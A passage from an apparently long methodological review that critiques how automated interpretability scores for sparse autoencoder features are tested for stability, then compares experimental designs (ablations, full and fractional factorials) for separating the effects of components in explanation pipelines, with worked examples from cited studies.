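| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
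| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The figures come from the paper's appendix, and the percentages in the main text differ somewhat. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that pipeline choices together affect every score more than the architecture does on both models, so differences between SAEs across papers may mostly reflect differences in pipelines.

### Whether the shares are comparable

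The percentages in each row add up to about 100 without the differences between features, although the formula includes those differences. The percentages therefore divide up only the variance assigned to the five factors. They do not show how large that variance is compared with the real differences between features, which a reader needs to know to judge whether the scores are usable.

The average scores also fit poorly with the shares. These are the simulation averages on Pythia:

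| Factor | Average under each setting | Range | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.705, 0.674, 0.663, 0.567 | 0.138 | 38 |
| Draw | 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081, −0.124 | 0.646 | 50 |
| Explaining model | 0.740, 0.753 | 0.013 | 5 |
| Paraphrase | 0.670, 0.649, 0.635, 0.634 | 0.036 | 4 |
| Architecture | 0.682, 0.602, 0.756 | 0.154 | 2 |

Changing the architecture moved the average score slightly more than changing the corpus did, but the corpus's share was 19 times as large. The corpus's share must therefore include more than shifts in the average, most likely rises and falls in individual features' scores from one corpus to another. Van der Ben and colleagues could measure these because they scored the same features on every corpus. Features in different SAEs don't correspond to each other, so an architecture's effect can appear only in the averages.

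If that is right, the decomposition compares unlike quantities. Researchers who rank SAEs by average score need to know how much each factor changes that average. By that measure, corpus and architecture matter about equally for simulation on Pythia, and only the draw matters much more than either.

Three architectures are also too few to estimate a variance well. If architecture averages are normally distributed, a 95% confidence interval for their variance with three architectures runs from about a quarter of the estimate to nearly 40 times it. The paper's interval for architecture's share of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia is 1% to 5%, which is so narrow that it probably accounts for the sampling of features but not of architectures.

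Each model had only one SAE per architecture, so the measured effect of architecture includes everything else that differed between the SAEs. On Apertus, the ReLU SAE had about 4,000 features active at a time, while the other two had 160. The Matryoshka SAE was smaller than the others and trained for more steps.

The one large architecture share, 15% for detection on Apertus, may not come from architecture. BatchTopK averaged 0.700 in that comparison and the other two averaged 0.62. But van der Ben and colleagues also used the BatchTopK SAE in their comparison of explaining models, where it averaged 0.617 with what appear to be the same settings. Some unrecorded difference between runs seems to change the score by as much as architecture supposedly does.

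### One factor at a time

Each experiment varied one factor and kept the others at a common setting, although the paper calls its design partially crossed. Crossing all five factors would take 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 480 combinations. The experiments cover 18 settings, some of which repeat the common one, and the formula has no interaction terms.

The most important untested effect is the interaction between corpus and architecture. If code lowers every SAE's score by 0.1, a paper that tests all its SAEs on code will still rank them correctly, and only comparisons with papers that use other corpora will be biased. If code lowers one architecture's scores more than another's, even comparisons within a paper depend on the corpus. Scoring the three architectures on all four corpora would distinguish these cases and require only 12 combinations.

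### The draw effect and intraclass correlation

Van der Ben and colleagues also measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC). Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by that variance plus the unwanted variance. Here the variance of interest is the real differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{features}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{features}} + \sigma^2_{\text{unwanted}}}$$

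An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores when the pipeline changes, while one below 0.5 means that the unwanted variance is larger than the variance between features. Versions of the ICC differ in how they treat a shift common to all features. For example, three features might score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on one draw and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on another, so that every score drops by 0.3 but the ranking stays the same.

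| Version | Treatment of a common shift | ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ignores it | 1.00 |
| Absolute agreement | Counts it as error | 0.47 |
| One-way | Assumes there is none | 0.28 |

Van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way version for draws, reasoning that each draw is a fresh random sample. It came out negative for simulation and purity on Pythia, which would mean no reliability. But the five draws have large common shifts. Their simulation averages on Pythia range from −0.124 to 0.522, although random sampling should move an average over 239 features by only about 0.02. On Apertus the same five draws averaged 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128, which ranks them in the same order as on Pythia.

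Independent random draws are very unlikely to produce this pattern. One possible cause is that each draw used the same random seed for every feature and both models, and so picked the same positions from every list of 100 passages. Whatever the cause, Liljequist and colleagues call the one-way ICC "invalid and misleading" when such shifts occur. The 50% share for draws may therefore depend heavily on which five selections were drawn.

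A new draw can also change both the description and the passages used to score it. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues infer that the scoring passages caused the instability, since the description barely changed. Scoring one fixed description on all five sets of passages would test this.

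More passages would probably help too. Detection here used ten activating and ten non-activating passages per feature, while Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each. If the passages are independent, using 100 of each would cut the sampling error to about a third, so the draw's share is partly due to the small size of the test.

### Noise or specialisation

A feature's description can change with the corpus without either version being wrong. One Pythia feature received a description about bacteria and infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code. The simulation scores were 0.874 and 0.793, so each description predicted the feature's activations well on its own corpus. The feature may represent a general idea of a virus, with each corpus showing one part of it. Treating the difference between descriptions as noise would penalise a feature for having a broad meaning.

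Other cases look more like noise or a failure to find any pattern. The descriptions of one Apertus feature were about titles on the Pile, the passive voice on Wikipedia and assembly language on code. Its purity fell from 0.533 on the Pile to 0.250 on C4, although both consist largely of web text.

The experiment cannot separate these possibilities because each description was written from and scored on the same corpus. Scoring each description on both corpora would help. If the Pile description fails on code and the code description succeeds there, the feature's behaviour in code differs from what the Pile description covers. If both descriptions fail on fresh passages from their own corpus, the original scores were probably due to luck.

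Paulo and colleagues found that the corpus had little effect, with a median detection score of 0.74 on RedPajama (a web collection) and 0.76 on the Pile. But the two collections are fairly similar, and a median can stay the same even if many individual scores change.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Van der Ben and colleagues therefore also compared which features came out on top. They took the $k$ best features under two settings and divided the number in both lists by the number in either. They then divided the result by its approximate value for random lists from $N$ features, $k/(2N-k)$, and called this ratio the lift. A lift of 1 means that the two lists agree no better than chance. These are the lifts for the top 20 features on Pythia:

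| Factor | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 1.21 | 1.60 | 2.61 | 3.52 |
| Draw | 1.43 | 1.76 | 3.80 | 1.35 |
| Explaining model | 9.03 | 4.20 | 9.03 | 11.46 |
| Paraphrase | 12.37 | 19.00 | 9.75 | 21.03 |

Average detection scores differ by at most 0.033 between corpora, yet the top-20 lists share only about three features. Some features' scores rise while others fall, and the changes cancel in the average. This matters to anyone who uses the scores to pick features for further study. A shift common to all features leaves rankings unchanged, so the low lifts across draws are better evidence of instability than the negative ICCs.

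Tied scores may cause some of this instability. In the paper's printed examples, the detection score is always 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 or 0.65. If that is typical, many features share the same score, and which of them enter the top 20 is a matter of chance.

Van der Ben and colleagues call fuzzing unreliable under every condition, though it has the highest lift across draws. Their average fuzzing scores are between 0.53 and 0.57 on Pythia and even lower on Apertus. Paulo and colleagues measured a median of 0.51 for random descriptions and about 0.76 for real ones. They used other models and more passages, but a test with scores as close to chance as van der Ben and colleagues' can hardly rank features reliably, so their finding that fuzzing is unreliable may not apply to better versions of the test.

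In a smaller comparison, the same paper reports that paraphrases by Gemini Flash give more stable rankings than paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. This comparison seems to be confounded by a change of subject model. The Gemini figures are identical to those for Apertus elsewhere in the paper, while the GPT-4o mini figures fit a pool of 267 features, the number tested on Pythia. When both paraphrasers are compared on Pythia, Gemini's paraphrases have the higher top-ten lift on three of the four scores, but GPT-4o mini's have the higher lift on fuzzing.

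### The proposed check and checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check that researchers can run before they interpret a score. It repeats the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the draw. The score passes if the average ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-$k$ lift is at least 2. They also ask papers to report:

- the corpus, with its name, size and domain
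- the number of activating examples and how the authors selected them
- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explaining model
- at least one measure of stability

The threshold for lift is lenient. With 250 features, two top-ten lists with a lift of 2 share fewer than one feature on average. A researcher who wants to study the ten best features should require much more agreement.

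The checklist also omits the scoring model, which van der Ben and colleagues held fixed and list among the sources of instability they did not study. *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which proposes a way of training SAEs, replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the scorer and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between the two sets of scores. The agreement is fairly good, but individual features could still change rank.

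A stable score can still be a poor measure of the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, points out that a flaw present under every setting adds no variance, so van der Ben and colleagues' design cannot detect it. In stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features, passages where the feature was active had 1.9 marked words on average, while inactive passages had 3.6. Given how many marks the inactive passages carried, a rule that only counted marks reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

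The scoring models may not have exploited this flaw, since removing it did not change the average score of the one model Chen retested. But a high fuzzing score on those passages is weak evidence for a description if counting marks scores higher. Chen also ran simulation scoring on passages cut at random positions, which removes similar clues about where the activation peaks. The correlation averaged 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between features, so the score on those passages depended on the description's content.

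## Experimental designs that separate components

Van der Ben and colleagues varied one factor at a time, so they could not tell whether the corpus affects some SAE architectures more than others. The combinations of settings an experiment runs determine whether it can answer such a question. The table compares the main designs for $k$ components with two settings each, where a run is one pipeline scored on the whole test set.

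| Design | Runs | What it identifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-pipeline comparison | 2 | The total difference | Every component's contribution |
| Matched comparison on one component | 2 | That component's effect at one setting of the others | Its effect at other settings |
| One-at-a-time removal | $k+1$ | Each component's effect in the full pipeline | Interactions |
| Cumulative addition | $k+1$ | Each component's gain in one order | Gains in any other order |
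| Full factorial | $2^k$ | All main effects and interactions | Effects of whatever stays fixed |
| Half fraction | $2^{k-1}$ | Main effects, if certain interactions are small | Which of two mixed effects is real |
| Variance decomposition | Depends on the runs behind it | How much the scores vary with each factor | Which setting is better |
| Randomised parts | One per part, plus the original | The score that remains without a part's learned content | How far the other parts compensate |

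A matched comparison is enough to answer a narrow question. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated two outputs of LIME on tabular data and found that LIME's feature ranking gave no systematic advantage in their task.

### Removing or adding one component at a time

The losses in a removal ablation can add up to more than the whole gain, as they did for RISE and SHAP. *Feature Engineering for Agents* (2025) reports a more extreme example. Its language-model pipeline for monitoring machine-learning systems had an accuracy of 88.3%. Removing one of three steps at a time lowered this to 20.5%, 23.1% and 69.2%. These losses add up to 152 points, far more than the pipeline's total accuracy.

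The paper concludes that every step is crucial, but removing a step can also hurt performance by leaving the next step with input it can't use. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) considers it more rigorous to replace a component with a simpler counterpart, if a natural one exists. The pipeline then still works, and the drop in performance measures what the more elaborate version adds.

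Interactions cause the same problem inside the models being explained. According to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), the effects of patching single attention heads do not necessarily predict the effect of patching them together. For 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating only the heads in the circuit.

Cumulative addition avoids losses that exceed the total, because its gains always add up to the difference between the first and last pipelines. The size of each gain, however, depends on the order. Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, built a detector that projects tabular data onto many directions and looks for points that stand out. The directions in which a point stands out also serve as its explanation. Diop added three mechanisms to a basic version and measured the AUC, the probability that a random anomaly gets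 a higher score than a random normal point:

| Version | AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.750 | |
| With a score for isolated points in projections with several clusters | 0.745 | −0.005 |
| With directions along single features as well | 0.752 | +0.007 |
| With an average over three random seeds as well | 0.756 | +0.004 |

Diop credits the single-feature directions with the largest gain. But the text also reports an AUC of about 0.752 for a version with these directions and without the cluster score or averaging over seeds. If that figure comes from the same datasets, the directions add only 0.002 to the basic version, and most of their 0.007 gain in the table comes from offsetting the loss caused by the cluster score. Averaging over seeds would then be the most useful addition.

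The differences are small and the table has no error bars, so neither order provides much evidence. The outcome measured is detection accuracy, although Diop calls explanation quality the paper's central claim.

Averaging over all orders of changing the components would remove the dependence on any one order, but it requires as many runs as a full factorial design. With three components, the six possible orders together pass through all eight combinations.

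### Looking for the fourth cell

With two components, a full factorial has only one more cell than a cumulative comparison. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund et al., 2026) proposes a method for choosing a small part of an image collection to train a classifier. The method combines SAE features, which replace the dense features of the vision model DINOv3, with a new selection objective. The paper compares the method with K-Center, an older objective that spreads the selection over the feature space.

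On NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, they selected 10% of the images. Switching K-Center to SAE features raised the classifier's accuracy by 1.1 points, and switching to the new objective added another 10.2. They conclude that most of the gain comes from the objective.

The calculation leaves out the new objective with dense features. Zhang and colleagues did run that combination, but its result is in a different table:

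| | Dense features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| K-Center | 31.6 | 32.7 |
| New objective | 34.9 | 42.9 |

If the objective is changed first, that change adds 3.3 points and the change in representation adds 8.0, which reverses the conclusion. The main effects are 6.75 points for the objective and 4.55 for the representation. The interaction, at 6.9, is larger than either, so a better summary is that each change helps more when combined with the other. When the selection contains 30% of the images, the two main effects are equal, at 1.25 points each.

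The original conclusion is better supported on Waterbirds, a test of whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. At 10%, changing the objective adds 7.4 or 10.5 points, depending on the representation, while changing the representation adds 0.6 or 3.7 points, depending on the objective.

Reporting results for all four combinations of two components makes it easy to check whether the effect of one depends on the other. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) reports an average AUC of 0.821 for a basic model, 0.848 with the original features added, 0.897 with a relaxed search for patterns, and 0.907 with both. The original features add 0.027 without the relaxed search and 0.010 with it.

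### The nine cases by design

The next table gives one central study for each of the nine earlier cases. It omits whole-pipeline comparisons, such as RISE against LIME, though several of the cases began with one.

| Case | Study | Design | What it could not estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer choice | Rao and colleagues | Factorial of methods and layers | Separate effects of network depth, coarseness and object-specific activations |
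| Propagation rules | Khakzar and colleagues | Matched pairs | Interaction of $\gamma$ with the rule for fully connected layers |
| Upsampling | Buono and colleagues | Partial crossing of methods and upsamplers | Their interaction on a score that ignores the map's scale |
| Perturbation methods | Pihlgren and Främling | Factorial with missing cells | Effects of the fill colour and of soft edges in the altered images |
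| Metric settings | Blücher and colleagues | Factorial of metric settings | Effects of most components inside the methods |
| Circuit discovery | Mueller and colleagues | Incomplete factorial | Interactions of the replacement value with the unit and with integrated gradients |
| Steering with SAE features | Arad and colleagues | Matched comparison of selection rules | Effect of selection on a fixed list of concepts |
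| SAE training | Korznikov and colleagues | Randomised parts | Interaction of encoder and decoder |
| Automated interpretability | Van der Ben and colleagues | Variance decomposition from one-at-a-time changes | Interaction of corpus and architecture |

Five of the nine gaps are interactions. In most of these cases, a few more cells would have been enough to estimate them.

### A design for three components

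Suppose a group wants to separate unit selection, propagation rule and upsampling on VGG19, with two settings each:

- **Unit selection:** the input pixels (0) or a middle convolutional layer (1)
- **Propagation rule:** gradient times activation (0) or LRP with $\gamma = 0.25$ in the convolutional layers (1)
- **Upsampling:** nearest neighbour (0) or bilinear (1)

Crossing them gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. But a map computed at the input already has one score for every pixel, so there is nothing to enlarge:

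| | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear |
|---|---|---|
| Input, gradient times activation | $Y_{00}$ | Same map |
| Input, LRP | $Y_{01}$ | Same map |
| Middle layer, gradient times activation | $Y_{100}$ | $Y_{101}$ |
| Middle layer, LRP | $Y_{110}$ | $Y_{111}$ |

Only six cells are distinct. Upsampling is a nested factor, one that exists only at certain settings of another factor. Its effect is an average over the two rules at the middle layer:

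$$U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{101} - Y_{100}) + (Y_{111} - Y_{110})\big]$$

If the group copied the input scores into the duplicate cells and ran a standard analysis, it would average $U$ with a zero effect at the input, and so report half the true value.

Nesting also gives the layer two different effects, one for each upsampler $u$:

$$L_u = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(Y_{10u} - Y_{00}) + (Y_{11u} - Y_{01})\big], \qquad L_1 - L_0 = U$$

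A statement about the layer's effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the upsampler. Six scores allow five independent comparisons, which here can be $L_0$, $U$, the effect of the rule, the interaction of rule and layer, and the interaction of rule and upsampling at the middle layer.

The experiment takes little compute because both upsamplers can enlarge the same map, so six cells need only four sets of attribution maps. With three layers (including the input), three rules and two upsamplers, there would be 3 + 2 × 3 × 2 = 15 distinct cells instead of 18, and they would need nine sets of maps.

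Choosing the last convolutional layer instead of a middle one would make the rule nested too. No convolutions remain above that layer, so $\gamma$ would have no effect. If LRP uses the ε-rule in the fully connected layers with ε close to zero, it gives practically the same map as gradient times activation. That would leave four distinct cells, and the experiment could not estimate any interaction between the rule and the other two components.

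The group could also redefine the nested factor as "no blur" versus "blur" with a fixed width, since bilinear upsampling includes a blur. A blur can apply to any finished map, including one from the input, so all eight cells exist. This slightly changes the question from how to enlarge a map to whether smoothing it helps.

### Running half of the cells

A group that can afford only four of those eight runs could use a half fraction. Write − and + for the two settings of each factor, and treat them as −1 and +1. The group chooses layer (A) and rule (B) freely and sets the blur (C) to their product, a recipe that statisticians call the generator $C = AB$. The last column contains invented scores for a case in which the layer has no effect, while the rule and the blur add 8 points, but only together:

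| Run | A: layer | B: rule | C = AB: blur | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | + | 50 |
| 2 | + | − | − | 50 |
| 3 | − | + | − | 50 |
| 4 | + | + | + | 58 |

The estimated effect of the layer is the average of runs 2 and 4 minus the average of runs 1 and 3:

$$\hat{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_2 + Y_4) - \tfrac{1}{2}(Y_1 + Y_3) = M_A + \tfrac{1}{2} I_{BC}$$

This gives 4 points for a component that does nothing. In these four runs, multiplying the B and C columns reproduces the A column, so no analysis can separate the layer's main effect from the interaction of rule and blur, a problem called aliasing. The rule's main effect is likewise aliased with the interaction of layer and blur, and the blur's with the interaction of layer and rule.

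The other four combinations, with $C = -AB$, would give an estimate of −4 for the layer. Averaging the two halves gives the correct value of zero. Researchers can therefore run a half fraction first and complete the full factorial if the results look suspicious.

One-at-a-time removal also takes four runs. In this example it would correctly show no loss for the layer, but a loss of 8 each for the rule and the blur, even though the whole gain is only 8. The half fraction is less sensitive to noise because it uses all four scores for every estimate. With equal noise in each run, its estimates have half the variance of a difference between two scores.

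Fractions are more useful with four or more components. A June 2026 study from outside interpretability is a good model. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, gave an AI coding agent up to four aids for writing the input files of GEOS, a simulator of underground processes:

- **R:** a semantic search over the documentation and examples
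- **S:** a check that keeps the agent from finishing with an invalid file
- **X:** the same check as a tool that the agent can call while it works
- **M:** a short reference sheet that is always in view

Ho and colleagues ran eight of the 16 combinations, three times each, using the generator $D = ABC$, which means M is on whenever an odd number of the other three aids is on. Each main effect is mixed only with a three-way interaction, which is usually small. The two-way interactions are mixed in pairs, so the R×S and X×M interactions, for example, share one estimate.

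On a similarity score from 0 to 1, the main effects were −0.037 for R, +0.011 for X, +0.008 for M and −0.008 for S. The spread of the repeated runs implies a standard error of about 0.009 for each, so only R's negative effect is clear. Ho and colleagues also ran one combination outside the fraction, S with X and M. The main effects predict a score of 0.923 for it, and the measured score was 0.911, a difference within the noise. Running an extra combination like this takes little extra work and tests whether interactions are small enough to ignore.

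These effects do not explain the study's main result, a rise from 0.720 to 0.789 on harder tasks. The study ran only three of the eight combinations on those tasks, too few to estimate four main effects. On the easier tasks, the agent scored 0.910 without aid, which left little room for improvement.

### Tuning, repetition and pairing

A complete set of cells can still mislead if some are tuned more than others. Diop found that using the true labels to choose the best value of one setting for each dataset would raise the AUC by 0.023. This gain is almost four times the 0.006 gain from the three mechanisms combined, although the two figures come from different sets of data. Diop presents it as a ceiling because real users of the detector would have no labels. Even so, unequal tuning could have a larger effect than every component in the ablation.

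Each cell needs the same number of tuning trials on the same validation data. Copying one cell's settings to the others can put them at a disadvantage, because those settings may not suit other combinations. Zhang and colleagues chose the weight of one term in their objective separately for each group of datasets, while K-Center has no such weight. Some of the objective's advantage may come from that extra choice.

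Krishnamachari recommends at least ten random seeds, and preferably 30, and warns against treating related measurements as independent. For example, a million data packets from one simulated network are a single experimental unit. By the same reasoning, explaining a thousand images on one classifier supports a conclusion only about that classifier. Conclusions about classifiers in general require several classifiers, and conclusions about an SAE design require several training runs. Repeating the explanation matters only for methods that use random sampling, such as RISE and LIME.

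Using the same images in every cell makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two pipelines' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.2 across 1,000 images, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. The standard error of the difference in mean scores is 0.009 if the analysis treats the two sets of scores as independent, and 0.004 if it takes the difference image by image. An interaction can also be calculated for each image, and resampling the images then gives a confidence interval.

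In a two-by-two design with equal noise in all four cells, detecting an interaction takes four times as many images as detecting a main effect of the same size, because the interaction's standard error is twice as large. A full factorial design with three components has seven effects, so measuring them on three metrics requires 21 tests, of which about one would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. Krishnamachari suggests the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of significant results that are false positives.

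### Interchangeable software

Crossing components is easier when software treats them as separate parts. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) describes a library that represents activations, gradients and attributions in a common format, so that one method's output can become another's input. The library works with any PyTorch model and includes more than 25 methods. In a comparison of seven libraries, Poupart also rates pyvene and zennit as composable, captum and inseq as partly composable, and nnsight and transformer_lens as not composable.

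Running every cell in one library also removes hidden differences in implementation. Nishankar and colleagues' two implementations of Grad-CAM, for example, gave very different stability scores on the same network. But a library may let users combine components that don't make sense together.

### Objections to large factorials

Testing every combination of ten components with two settings each takes 1,024 runs. A fractional factorial design needs far fewer, and can cover eight such components in 16 runs without confounding any main effect with a two-way interaction. The compute required also depends on which components vary. A new upsampler or aggregation step can reuse stored results, while a new SAE architecture requires training. Even a small factorial design is impractical when a single run takes more than a week, as exact patching did on the larger models in the circuit benchmark. In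 that case, researchers can cross the components on a small model, but the interactions may differ on a large one.

Another objection is that many combinations are meaningless. For example, applying Grad-CAM's averaging at the input only recolours the photograph, and including that cell would misleadingly lower the main effect of averaging. This is a strong reason not to report main effects alone, but a weaker reason not to run the cells, because a poor result at one setting shows where a component stops working. Authors can report each component's effect at the settings people would actually use and leave out combinations that cannot be defined.

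Some researchers may also object that they designed their method as a whole, so testing its parts separately misses the point. Covert and colleagues' surrogate model partly supports this objection, since it did well only when paired with the right summary. But showing that parts work only together means showing an interaction, which requires testing each part without the other. Researchers who claim only that their finished tool beats another don't need a factorial design. They can compare the whole pipelines, as long as they don't credit the result to one component.

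### What to report

A search found no survey of how often explanation papers include component ablations. In the closest one, *Position* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues used a language model to answer 20 questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. By this count, 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution, 74% compared it with existing methods, and 56% reported a faithfulness test. None of the 20 questions concerned ablations. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) counted human evaluations instead and found them in 128 of 18,254 papers.

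Researchers seem to favour ablations that change one component at a time. *AblationBench* (2025), a benchmark for planning ablations automatically, also had people write plans by hand. For each ablation, they filled in a form by naming a component and choosing whether to remove, replace or add it. The form had no separate entry for combinations.

The problems in the nine cases suggest what a paper should report when it credits a component with a gain:

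- the setting of every component in every pipeline, including those that stay fixed
- which cells ran, which could not exist, and which were too expensive
- the settings of the other components at which each effect holds
- the order of additions in a cumulative table, with at least one other order
- the generator of a fractional design and the effects it mixes
- for randomised parts, whether the remaining parts trained again afterwards
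- the tuning budget for each cell and the data used for tuning
- the score of every cell on every input

The last item matters most for later work, because with those scores other researchers can calculate interactions that the original paper did not analyze and add missing cells without repeating the whole experiment.
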